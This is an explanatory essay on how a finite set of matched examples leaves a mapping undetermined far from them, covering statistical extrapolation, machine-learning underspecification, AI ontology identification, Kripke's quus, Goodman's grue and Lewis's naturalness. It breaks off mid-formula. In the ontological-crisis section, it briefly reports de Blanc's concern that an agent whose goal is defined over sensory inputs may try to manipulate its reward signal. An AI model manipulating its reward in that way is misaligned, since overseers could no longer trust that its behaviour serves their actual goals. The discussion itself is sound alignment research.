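# Mappings that fit every anchor but diverge far from the anchors

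## What anchors fix and what they leave open

A mapping between two descriptions of the world is a rule that matches each item in one description with its counterpart in the other, as a bilingual dictionary or a sensor calibration does. People usually build the rule from a finite list of known pairs and then apply it to items outside the list. The question of how far the known pairs constrain the rule for those other items comes up in philosophy, mathematics, surgery and machine learning.

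Take one room and two descriptions of it. A building controller records readings from three instruments. A person who works there uses ordinary words and degrees Celsius. Somebody walks around with a notebook and writes down which reading went with which description:

| Controller's record | Person's description |
|---|---|
| Lamp socket draws 0 amperes | The lamp is off |
| Lamp socket draws 0.4 amperes | The lamp is on |
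| Door contact reads 0 | The door is shut |
| Door contact reads 1 | The door is open |
| Temperature probe reads 100 | It is 20 °C |
| Temperature probe reads 110 | It is 22 °C |

Then a colleague unplugs the lamp and plugs a heater into the same socket, and the current rises to 9 amperes. No row in the table covers this case. Under one rule that fits every row, the lamp is on whenever the current exceeds 0.2 amperes. Under another, it is on only when the current is between 0.2 and 0.6 amperes. The rules disagree about the heater, and the narrower one is right. But if the lamp were plugged back in with a brighter bulb that drew 0.8 amperes, the wider rule would be right.

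Each row is an *anchor*, which is an input and the output that the mapping must give for it. The *intended mapping* is the one the notebook's owner wanted for all inputs, not only those in the table. Nobody has to be able to write it down, and it may have no output for some inputs. For example, in the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one reader doubts that the true rule for recognising a diamond needs an answer for a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and reassembles.

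The *map class* is the family of mappings a method can choose from, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a given design. The *surviving candidates* are the members of the class that fit every anchor. Learning theorists call this set the version space, and each new example rules out the candidates that conflict with it. If surviving candidates disagree on inputs that matter, the anchors underdetermine the mapping.

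### Adding a function that is zero at every anchor

Let x be the probe's reading. The function f(x) = 0.2x gives 20 degrees at a reading of 100 and 22 at 110, so it fits both temperature rows. Let g(x) = c(x − 100)(x − 110), where c is any number. Because g is zero at both anchors, f + g also fits them. With c = 0.001, f and f + g differ by 0.025 degrees at a reading of 105 and by 9 degrees at 200, where f gives 40 and f + g gives 49. With a suitable c, f + g can give any temperature at 200.

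Nothing here depends on the numbers. For anchors (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and g(xᵢ) = 0 for every i, then f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ) = yᵢ. The converse holds too: subtract one surviving candidate from another and the difference is zero at every anchor. The surviving candidates are therefore f plus every g that the map class permits, and no amount of checking against the anchors can separate one g from another. Only a restriction on g constrains the mapping elsewhere. (Where the outputs are words there is nothing to add, but one can still change the rule's answer at any input that is not an anchor.)

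Some restrictions remove the freedom entirely. If the map class contains only straight lines, g must be a straight line with two zeros, which makes it zero everywhere. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) states the general requirement that the values of a function where data exist must determine the whole function. Weaker restrictions leave a range of possible answers. If the output can change by at most L per unit of distance, two functions that agree on the data can differ by up to 2Lδ at a distance δ from it, as *Engression* (2023) records, because one can rise at the maximum rate while the other falls at that rate. If the only requirement is that the output never falls as the input rises, the possible difference has no limit.

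Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions statisticians use to extrapolate into three groups. Some fix a formula, such as a linear one, for the whole input space. Some extend a property like smoothness or periodicity from the observed range to the rest. Others rely on a known mechanism, such as a physical law. Observations within the observed range may make such an assumption plausible, but they cannot confirm that it holds outside.

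### Near the anchors and far from them

The g in the temperature example was tiny between the anchors and large beyond them only because of the particular function chosen. The function 5 sin(π(x − 100)/10) is also zero at both anchors, but it shifts the answer by 5 degrees at a reading of 105. The anchors limit the shift at readings between them only if something also limits how fast g can vary.

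*Interpolation* means applying a mapping between anchors. *Extrapolation* means applying it outside the anchored region, which consists of the inputs close to some anchor by a stated measure of distance. The convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point, is a poor guide to where a mapping can be trusted, though many writers count any new input inside it as interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions: in the limit of large d, the hull contains new points only if the number of data points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that formula gives about eleven trillion data points. They also passed ImageNet photographs through a trained image classifier, kept 30 of the 512 numbers it computes for each, and found only 1%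 of the test photographs inside the hull of about a million training photographs. Classifiers of this kind work well on such photographs anyway. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a geometric reason why the hull is a poor guide, which is that a point just outside it may have close neighbours in the data, while a point inside may sit in a wide gap. The same paper still expects points outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases.

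*Coverage* is how well the anchors are spread over the inputs on which the mapping will be used. A thousand temperature anchors with readings between 100 and 110 would give good coverage for an office but not for a sauna.

### Three sources of divergence

A mapping can fit its anchors and still be wrong far from them because small errors in the anchors grow with distance. Suppose the true temperature in the last row was 22 °C but the notebook has 22.2. The line through the two rows then has a slope of 0.22 instead of 0.2, and at a reading of 200 it gives 42 °C instead of 40. The error grows from 0.2 degrees to 2 because 200 is ten times as far from the first anchor as the second anchor is. This happens even though a straight line is the right form of map and only one line fits both anchors. More accurate measurements or anchors further apart would reduce the error.

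The map class may also not contain the intended mapping. If the probe's response is curved, a straight line can pass through both rows, but no straight line will be right everywhere. The lamp rule has a worse problem. A small heater might also draw exactly 0.4 amperes, and then no rule that takes only the current as input can be right about both the heater and the lamp. More anchors may expose the failure, as a third temperature row off the line would, but only a larger class or a richer input can fix it.

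A larger class, however, is more likely to contain several mappings that fit equally well, the intended one among them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, isolate this problem with a simulated epidemic. They generate infections from a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. They then fit the same model to the early part of the outbreak, so the class is certain to contain the true mapping. But early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data fix only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. At the peak, the model has about 30% of the population infectious in the first case and about 1.5% in the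 second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and which one the fitting program returns depends on its starting point.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The predictors performed comparably on British patients, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so a predictor's score on British patients was almost no help in choosing one for the other group.

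D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where the best fit to the training data is itself wrong for the job. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining a model from different random starting points helps to distinguish the two problems. If the resulting copies share a defect, the fault probably lies in the data or the class of mappings. If they differ, the anchors don't determine which behavior is learned, and comparing the copies doesn't show which one is right.

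The cause of the divergence varies from case to case. In surgical navigation, where software aligns a scan with markers on the patient, the map can have the correct form but diverge because of errors in the anchors. A linear map between the vocabularies of two languages may have the wrong form. Finitely many worked sums are consistent with rules other than addition, even if every sum is correct.

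### Goals that outlive the ontology they were written in

A mapping of this kind can determine what an agent with a goal tries to bring about. An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states that an agent or a person uses to describe the world. A programmer who gives an artificial agent a goal writes it in some ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens when the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, and called it an ontological crisis when the old goal has no clear meaning in the new terms. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature. In its ontology, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its utility function (the rule that scores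 each state by how desirable it is) no longer has the input it was defined on.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same through any change of theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc proposes a mapping φ from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. If U scores old states, then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) scores new ones. φ may map a new state to a probability distribution over several old states. De Blanc chooses φ without a list of matched states. He considers only models with finitely many hidden states and identical sets of actions and sensor signals, and he looks for φ together with a map in the reverse direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. To test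 the maps, he translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. A computer search minimizes the total mismatch over all actions, in both directions, along with the mismatch in predicted sensor signals.

He tried this on an agent that believes it stands in a corridor with four places. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The search got stuck at several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It mapped the new second place to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the middle place to the old second or third with probability about one half each.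 The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

The goal in this example concerned an end of the corridor, and the sensors distinguish both ends, so the shared signals anchored the mapping at the place that mattered for the goal. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same φ would give a utility of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. Nothing in either model shows whether the programmer would accept that. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

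Later writers often use the goal of producing diamond as an example. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties with it. The true physics may go deeper than anyone knows, so that "carbon atom" lacks a final definition. Or people may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model of its surroundings. Anchors may help with the second difficulty. People label some of the agent's internal states, such as those that occur when a diamond is plainly in its vault, and a learning method extends the labels to the rest.

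That plan assumes that a translation exists. Two agents can predict the same observations while using different internal variables, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation between those variables must exist. Suppose the agents agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, and each agent's internal variable accounts for all the dependence between those quantities. Then the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if each observable alone determines the first agent's variable. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition, since it can be determined from any one of several distant chunks of the gas. De Blanc's temperature goal might therefore survive the loss of atoms better than his description suggests. But the theorem establishes only that a translation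 exists, not which of the candidates that fit a list of anchors is the right one.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) study a current version of the problem in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. Their agents plan inside a world model, a learned simulator whose internal states are strings of numbers with no obvious meaning. The reward is defined in human terms, such as the agent's coordinates on a floor plan of four rooms, and a network translates internal states into those terms. The researchers train the agent on a goal in one room, then move the goal to the opposite room without collecting new data. If the network gets no coordinate labels, it can learn any translation that suffices for the training task. If only some positions are labelled, the network may assign unlabelled states to labelled positions, and the agent then predicts reward where there is none.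 The researchers penalise overconfident translations to discourage this.

When the agents could rely only on planning, they succeeded in 75.6% of test episodes with labels everywhere and 69.6% with partial labels, compared with 79.3% for planning in a perfect simulator. The drop with partial labels is small, but the tests included only goals at labelled positions. The partial labels were at the centres of the rooms, and so were the new goals. In a box-pushing puzzle, the labels also included the test targets. The results therefore do not show how well the agents would reach goals at unlabelled positions, where mappings that fit every anchor can still differ.

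The question matters more under optimization, because the mapping's own scores then determine which inputs it is applied to. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who fits a model to measured proteins and then searches for a new protein that the model rates above all of them. They call this feedback covariate shift, since the training data shape the model and the model selects the next inputs. The error on the selected proteins has no known relationship to the error on the measured ones. Such a search can query the model at inputs drastically different from its training data, according to *Beyond the training set* (2023), and *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) adds that the predictions must also hold for the proteins that the search examines on the way. A g that is large only in a remote part of the input space will rarely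 matter if inputs arrive at random, but a search for the highest value of f + g will tend towards the places where g is large and positive.

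## Addition and its rivals: a rule fixed only by finitely many examples

Suppose a person has done thousands of sums, but none with a number as large as 57 in it. Each sum is an anchor. Someone now asks for 68 + 57, and the person says 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who objects that the answer should be 5. According to the sceptic, the person has always used "plus" for a function that Kripke names quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it as ⊕:

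- x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Quus and addition agree on every sum the person has done, so the difference between them is zero at every anchor, like the g added to the temperature rule above. At the pair (68, 57), the difference is 120. Teaching the person that 68 + 57 = 125 would rule out quus, but not a similar function that starts to differ from addition at a million. People have worked out only finitely many sums, so a rival can always differ from addition at numbers larger than any they have used.

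The sceptic accepts arithmetic but asks, as Verheggen puts it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, what makes the person so sure of having meant plus in the past and not quus. He claims that no fact about the person settles the matter, so even someone who knew everything about their behavior and their mind would find nothing that made 125 the right answer. This is a worse problem than the one with the temperature probe, where the room had a true temperature at a reading of 200 whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the sceptic is right, there is no intended mapping beyond the anchors.

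### Dispositions, simplicity and feelings

An obvious reply is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language"* (1990) points out that most of Kripke's attack concerns this reply. Kripke's first objection is that some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them to the end, and so has no disposition to give their sum. Appealing to what the person would say with unlimited memory and an unlimited lifespan doesn't help, because nobody knows what a human being altered that much would say. Stipulating that the altered person would still carry out what they originally meant assumes that they meant something definite, which the sceptic denies.

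People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If meaning is just disposition, this person means by "plus" a function whose value there is 115, and has made no mistake. Kripke's last objection is that a disposition only predicts what someone will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what they ought to say. Appealing to a calculator doesn't help, because it too has a largest number it can handle and parts that wear out, and to say which of its outputs are malfunctions, one has to know what its designer meant it to compute.

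Addition seems simpler than quus, but Kripke argues that this does not answer the sceptic. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function a person meant. A detective who prefers the simplest account of a murder, for example, already assumes that someone committed it. Kripke's argument works, but simplicity could still be good evidence for anyone who already accepts that the person meant one of the two functions, though they would need a way to measure it.

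Even if meaning addition had its own feeling, which the person could recognise by introspection, that feeling would not determine how to apply the rule. Kripke asks the reader to imagine that it is like a headache that comes with every thought of "+". A headache has no bearing on whether to answer 125 or 5. An explicit instruction, such as "put two heaps of marbles together and count the lot", would have more content. But the person has also used the word "count" only finitely many times, and may have meant "quount", which gives the ordinary result unless one of the two heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5.

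The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's own response, the "sceptical solution", which accepts that no such fact exists. Kripke looks instead at when a community accepts that someone is adding, which is roughly when that person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. This fairly describes how teachers treat pupils, but a community has also done only finitely many sums, and each check adds only one more anchor.

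### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman had already built a case of this kind for predicates in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and Kripke saw the likeness, according to *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first dug up after the date will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

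Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial, because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is green and nobody does. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

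Addition looks just as contrived when defined from other operations. Let x ⊗ y be 5 when both numbers are below 57 and x + y otherwise. Someone who starts with ⊕ and ⊗ must define addition in two pieces, as ⊕ when both numbers are below 57 and ⊗ otherwise. The length of a definition therefore measures simplicity only relative to a vocabulary.

Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people have a long record of using "green" to make predictions, and he called such predicates entrenched. Entrenchment ranks the candidates by the history of human speech, so "grue" would have ranked higher if people had used it that way instead.

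### Sentences that nobody utters

A language is also a mapping, from sentences to the conditions under which they are true, and speakers supply anchors for only a small part of it. Almost all meaningful English sentences are more than a million words long, since there are infinitely many sentences and only finitely many short ones (Lewis 1992, *Meaning Without Use*). Lewis had earlier proposed that a population uses a language L when, by convention, its members avoid uttering sentences that are false in L and expect the same of each other. Stephen Schiffer raised an objection that Lewis calls the meaning-without-use problem. A second language could agree with English on every sentence anybody utters or might utter, and assign wild meanings to the rest. English speakers would conform to both languages equally well, because they never utter the sentences on which the two differ.

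Lewis at first tried to show that use bears even on sentences nobody says. He suggested that a listener might think someone is slightly more likely to utter a given long sentence if it is true than if it is false. Both probabilities are minute, but their ratio would still favour English over the rival language. John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that the probabilities are exactly zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Lewis rejects this because he thinks someone is less likely to utter a particular million-word sentence than a particular thousand-word one, and that comparison would make no sense if both probabilities were zero.

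He gives up his own solution anyway, for a better reason. If a listener did hear an enormous sentence full of nested clauses and cross-references, they would think the speaker wanted to win a bet, was filibustering or had gone mad. These explanations have little to do with whether the sentence is true, so the ratio is close to one and cannot distinguish English from its rival.

Lewis replaces it with extrapolation. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences that people use, those meanings fix the rules of grammar, and the rules fix the meanings of all the other sentences. He and Hawthorne had both avoided this answer because of Kripke's challenge, since many sets of rules produce the used sentences with the same meanings but differ on other sentences. Lewis now thinks they should not have worried. He distinguishes "straight" grammars, which include any that a linguist would seriously propose,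 from "bent" ones. His example of a bent grammar is ordinary English grammar with one extra rule, by which any expression containing the word "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. He says that extrapolating means continuing with the same straight rules, and that the bent ones were never candidates.

This is a restriction on the map class, and it works only if all the straight grammars that fit the used sentences agree on the others. Lewis hopes they do. He admits there is "no ironclad guarantee", but takes comfort in the size and variety of the used part of the language. He is right to rely on coverage, because straightness alone does not ensure agreement. For example, one straight rule that fits the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is to double the last number, which gives 32 next. Another is to mark points on a circle, join every pair with a line, and count the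 largest number of regions the lines can cut the disc into. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. Nobody would call either rule bent. One more anchor, the sixth term, is enough to separate these two rules, but no finite number of anchors excludes every bent rule.

The preference for straight rules matters even for sentences that people use. Lewis imagines a population of devout theists and two languages they might be speaking. A certain sentence means that Max likes cookies in the first language and that God knows that Max likes cookies in the second. These people think it very improbable that one could be true without the other, so their habits of speech fit both languages about equally well. Grammar settles the choice in favor of the first, since the sentence contains words for "Max", "likes" and "cookies" but none for "God" or "knows".

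### Naturalness

Lewis explained what makes one rule straighter than another using a distinction he had defended in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Any collection of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to some property, but only some properties mark real resemblances and help to explain what things do. Lewis called these properties, such as having a particular electric charge, natural. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Because these definitions start from the perfectly natural properties rather than from anybody's vocabulary, "green" and "grue" are no longer symmetrical.

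Natural properties are better candidates for what a word means, whatever speakers do. Lewis applied this to Kripke's case in the same paper. Addition is not perfectly natural, but quus is less natural because its definition needs an extra "either … or". A person can mean quus, for instance by deciding to use it from then on. Without some such decision, the person means addition. Philosophers often sum up Lewis's view as "meaning = use plus naturalness", a reading that *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* calls orthodox and tries to improve on.

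Lewis's reply rules out defining a straight rule as one that has a short expression in our language. If straightness helps to determine what words mean, that definition is circular. One can instead treat the distinction between natural and unnatural as a basic, unexplained fact, or explain it with a theory of universals, which are real features that different things literally share. Either option involves more metaphysics than some philosophers want, and Lewis accepts this with the words "so be it". Physics suggests some perfectly natural properties, such as charge and mass. It is less clear how a chain of definitions would lead from these to addition, although almost everybody agrees that addition is more natural than quus.

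Lewis explains what the person meant by "plus", but not how a learner who has only the list of sums could find it out. A learner who ranks addition first and one who ranks quus first both get every past sum right, and neither can tell from the list which ranking is better. People easily agree about such cases, so they presumably share a ranking, though it may not be the one that Lewis's natural properties would give.

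Lewis allows that human brains may contain a grammar, and that it may be a bent one that diverges from the straight extrapolation somewhere beyond the sentences people use. He holds that the straight extrapolation would still give the correct meanings. Otherwise, he argues, anyone who extrapolates to answer a question about grammar is making a risky guess about the hidden workings of the brain. Someone who wants to predict what speakers would accept has a reason to care about those workings.

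People sometimes intend a mapping that looks irregular. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A child who has seen only clock sums that stay within twelve, such as 3 + 4, and who expects ordinary addition, will answer 14 for 9 + 5. One correction is enough to show the child that the rule is different. A ranking that puts ordinary addition first supplies a default, which does harm when it is wrong and no anchor has yet revealed the error.

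### Four people and four spoons

The mathematician Max Newman found the same difficulty in a theory of scientific knowledge more than fifty years before Kripke's book. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who held that people know only the structure of the parts of the world they do not perceive. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are.

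One of Newman's examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, with a line between neighbours, have the same structure. Some relation with this structure also exists among any four things, such as four spoons, because one can assign each thing to a dot and call two things related when their dots are neighbours. The statement that some relation with a given structure exists therefore conveys only how many things there are, and Newman concluded that Russell's theory left nothing else to know about the unperceived world.

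The outcome changes if someone specifies the relation. There are 24 ways to match the four people with the four dots. If any relation will do, all of them are acceptable, since each matching defines a relation of its own. If neighbouring dots must stand for people who know each other, only 8 remain. An anchor now gives the correct dot for one person:

| Anchors | Matchings left if any relation will do | Matchings left if neighbours must know each other |
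|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 |
| A's dot | 6 | 2 |
| A's and B's dots | 2 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the anchors for A and B determine where C and D go. In the middle column, the anchors only rule out A's and B's dots for C and D, so C and D can still swap places. De Blanc's corridor resembles the right-hand column, because both of the agent's models included definite predictions about what each action would do.

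### Keeping the observational words

Russell could answer that science is more than bare structure, since some of its words refer to things people can see. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, state his view in this stronger form. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, they keep the observational terms of a theory and replace each theoretical term with "there is some property" or "there is some relation", which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence. The observational terms serve as anchors, and the theory has to determine the meanings of the theoretical terms.

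A panel with two lamps shows how much freedom is left. According to a theory, there are two parts behind the panel, and exactly one of them is live. Each lamp is wired to its own part and glows exactly when that part is live. The theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the words "lamp" and "glows" and states that there are two hidden parts, some property that exactly one of them has, and some way of pairing lamps with parts, such that a lamp glows exactly when its part has the property.

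Suppose the left lamp glows and the right one doesn't. Either part could have the property, and there are two ways to pair parts with lamps, so there are four combinations. The observation excludes the two in which the left lamp is dark and the right one lit, and nothing favours either of the remaining two. Worse, the Ramsey sentence is true even if the hidden parts are lumps of wax and a battery in the left lamp makes it glow, because exactly one lump has the property of being the first lump, and that lump can be paired with the left lamp. The sentence would be false only if both lamps or neither glowed, or if the number of parts behind the panel were not two.

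Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that a theory's Ramsey sentence follows by logic and set theory alone whenever the theory is consistent, its observational consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things. Ketland proves a slightly corrected version in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). A theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model (a system of objects and relations in which all its statements hold) whose observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world and whose unobservable part has the right number of members.

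The correction is needed because a theory can have only true observational consequences and still have no such model. Ketland's example comes from arithmetic and treats statements about numbers as the observations. Everything his theory implies about numbers alone is true, yet every model of it contains extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. This doesn't help Russell, because the theoretical terms still only have to meet the conditions of fit and number.

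### Which properties count

The lumps of wax satisfy the Ramsey sentence because "some property" covers every property, including being the first lump. Excluding relations that are merely lists of pairs does not solve the problem, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain, following Newman. Suppose a relation on four objects merely lists three pairs, the first object with each of the others. If we label the first object with the Latin letter a and the others with the Greek letters α, β and γ, then the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" holds between exactly the same objects, and it is more than a list. Newman also considered requiring the relation to be important. Since the theory specifies only which things these relations connect, importance would have to be an unanalysable feature of the world. Newman thought that absurd, though Lewis later accepted something very close to it.

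The corresponding repair for Ramsey sentences is to let "some property" cover only natural properties. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, examine this restriction but prefer to add expressions about necessity, such as "it is a law of nature that". This addition excludes the property of being the first lump of wax. The first lump always has that property, but the left lamp goes out if the battery goes flat, so no law links the two. The addition does not exclude an invented property that the first lump has exactly when the left lamp glows and the second lump has exactly when the right one does. That link holds by definition, so no change in the battery can break it. Excluding this property again requires saying that some properties are better candidates than others.

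The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that anyone who can tell natural classes from unnatural ones knows more than structure, and so has given up Russell's position. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) replies that without privileged sets there would be no structure to know. A mathematical group, for example, is a set of elements together with privileged triples, which record the result of combining each pair of elements. This is a good reply for Russell's followers. Psillos's objection matters less for a learner, who loses nothing by knowing more than structure but lacks a source for that knowledge.

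A restriction to natural properties that is strict enough to exclude the wax may also separate theories that differ only in notation, as *Ramsey equivalence* goes on to show. Suppose one theory is that something is F, and another is that something is not G. If G just means "not F", the theories differ only in notation. But if the only natural property in some world is one that everything has, then it is true that something has a natural property and false that something lacks one, so the two Ramsey sentences differ in truth value.

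Anchors fix a mapping's values only at the anchors themselves, unless we also rank the candidate mappings or exclude some of them. Without that, the sums of numbers below 57 are compatible with any answer to 68 + 57. Anyone who answers 125 has already used a ranking or rule that did not come from those sums.

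## Extending a measured function: what smoothness buys with distance

With measured quantities, people usually rank candidate functions by smoothness, since they expect nearby inputs to have similar outputs. How much the candidates can differ at a given distance from the anchors depends on how strong a form of smoothness is assumed. Two anchors are enough to compare these forms. Suppose an unknown function f is 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, and we want its value at x = 0.5, between the anchors, and at x = 4, well outside them.

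### A limit on the slope

Suppose first that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. An anchor (xᵢ, yᵢ) then keeps f(x) within L·d(x, xᵢ) of yᵢ, where d is the distance between the two inputs. Every anchor imposes its own limits, so f(x) must satisfy all of them:

maxᵢ [yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ)] ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ [yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ)]

These are the McShane–Whitney limits. If L = 1, the first anchor allows values from −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and the second allows values from 0 to 1, which leaves 0 to 0.5. At x = 4, the first anchor allows −4 to 4, and the second narrows this to −2.5 to 3.5.

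Between the two anchors, each rules out some values that the other allows. Beyond x = 1, the first anchor rules out nothing more, and the range of possible values widens by 2 for every unit of distance. Adding a thousand anchors between 0 and 1 would not narrow the range at x = 4.

Tightening these limits requires a further assumption, because the upper and lower limits are both functions that fit every anchor and whose slope never exceeds L. Weighted averages of the two give every value in between. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) therefore uses the gap between the limits to measure how strongly the anchors constrain the function at a given point.

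L must be at least 0.5, because f rises by 0.5 over one unit, but the anchors cannot show that any given L is high enough. With L = 0.5, f(0.5) must be exactly 0.25, and f(4) can be anywhere from −1 to 2. With L = 2, f(4) can be anywhere from −5.5 to 6.5.

When a mapping has several outputs, applying the formula to each one separately gives an extension whose overall slope may exceed L by a factor that depends on the number of outputs (*Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences*, 2020). If both spaces have ordinary Euclidean distance, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that some other extension keeps the same L.

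Extra inputs are a bigger problem than extra outputs. Eleven anchors spaced 0.1 apart cover the interval from 0 to 1, but a grid with the same spacing in a ten-dimensional cube needs 11¹⁰ anchors, or about 26 billion. With many inputs, most points are far from every anchor, and a slope limit alone only loosely constrains the function's values there.

### Gaussian processes

A slope limit gives a range but does not make any value in it more likely than another. A Gaussian process does. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user chooses an average function, here zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. After conditioning on the anchors, the value at x has a normal distribution with

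mean = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

X stands for the anchors' inputs and y for their outputs. K is the matrix of covariances between anchors, and k(x, X) lists the covariances between x and each anchor. The first term of the variance is the prior variance, the uncertainty without any anchors. The second term is how much the anchors reduce it.

A popular kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is close to zero when the distance d is more than a few times the length ℓ. Far from the anchors, every entry of k(x, X) is therefore close to zero, so the second term vanishes and the variance returns to its prior value. The mean returns to zero for the same reason. With ℓ = 1 and the two anchors above, the prediction at 0.5 is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.17. At 4, the prediction is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1.00, its prior value.

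This looks like an honest admission of ignorance, but the figure of 1.00 comes from the person who chose the kernel. Other kernels fit the same two anchors exactly and give quite different answers at x = 4:

| Assumption built into the kernel | Prediction at 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance fades with ℓ = 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Covariance fades with ℓ = 3 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| The function is a straight line | 2.00 | 0 |
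| The function repeats every 3 units | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two leave no uncertainty, yet they contradict each other. The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so surprising measurements do not change the variance unless the user also revises the kernel. In practice, people tune ℓ to the anchors, but this cannot distinguish kernels that differ only outside the anchored region.

### Analytic functions

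Sines, exponentials and polynomials are analytic functions, a far more rigid class. An analytic function equals the sum of its Taylor series near every point. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree wherever both can be continued, so exact values on an interval would determine the function completely. A finite list of anchors is not enough, because the sine wave added to the temperature rule earlier is analytic and zero at both anchors.

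Even small measurement errors are also enough to spoil the result. Between −π and π, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial never differ by more than 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses this pair to show that a network's builder cannot tell from a low error on the training range whether to assume a periodic function or a polynomial. Data from slightly outside the range can settle the choice, because the two functions already differ by about 1 at x = 5.

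Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out how fast the error grows. They start with values at equally spaced points between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most ε. They also assume that f extends into the complex plane as an analytic function bounded by Q, at least inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 whose half-axes add up to ρ. A larger ρ means a smoother function. The ellipse crosses the real axis at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and their result covers any x from 1 up to that point. With enough samples, the error at x is of the order of

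Q·(ε/Q)^α(x), where α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

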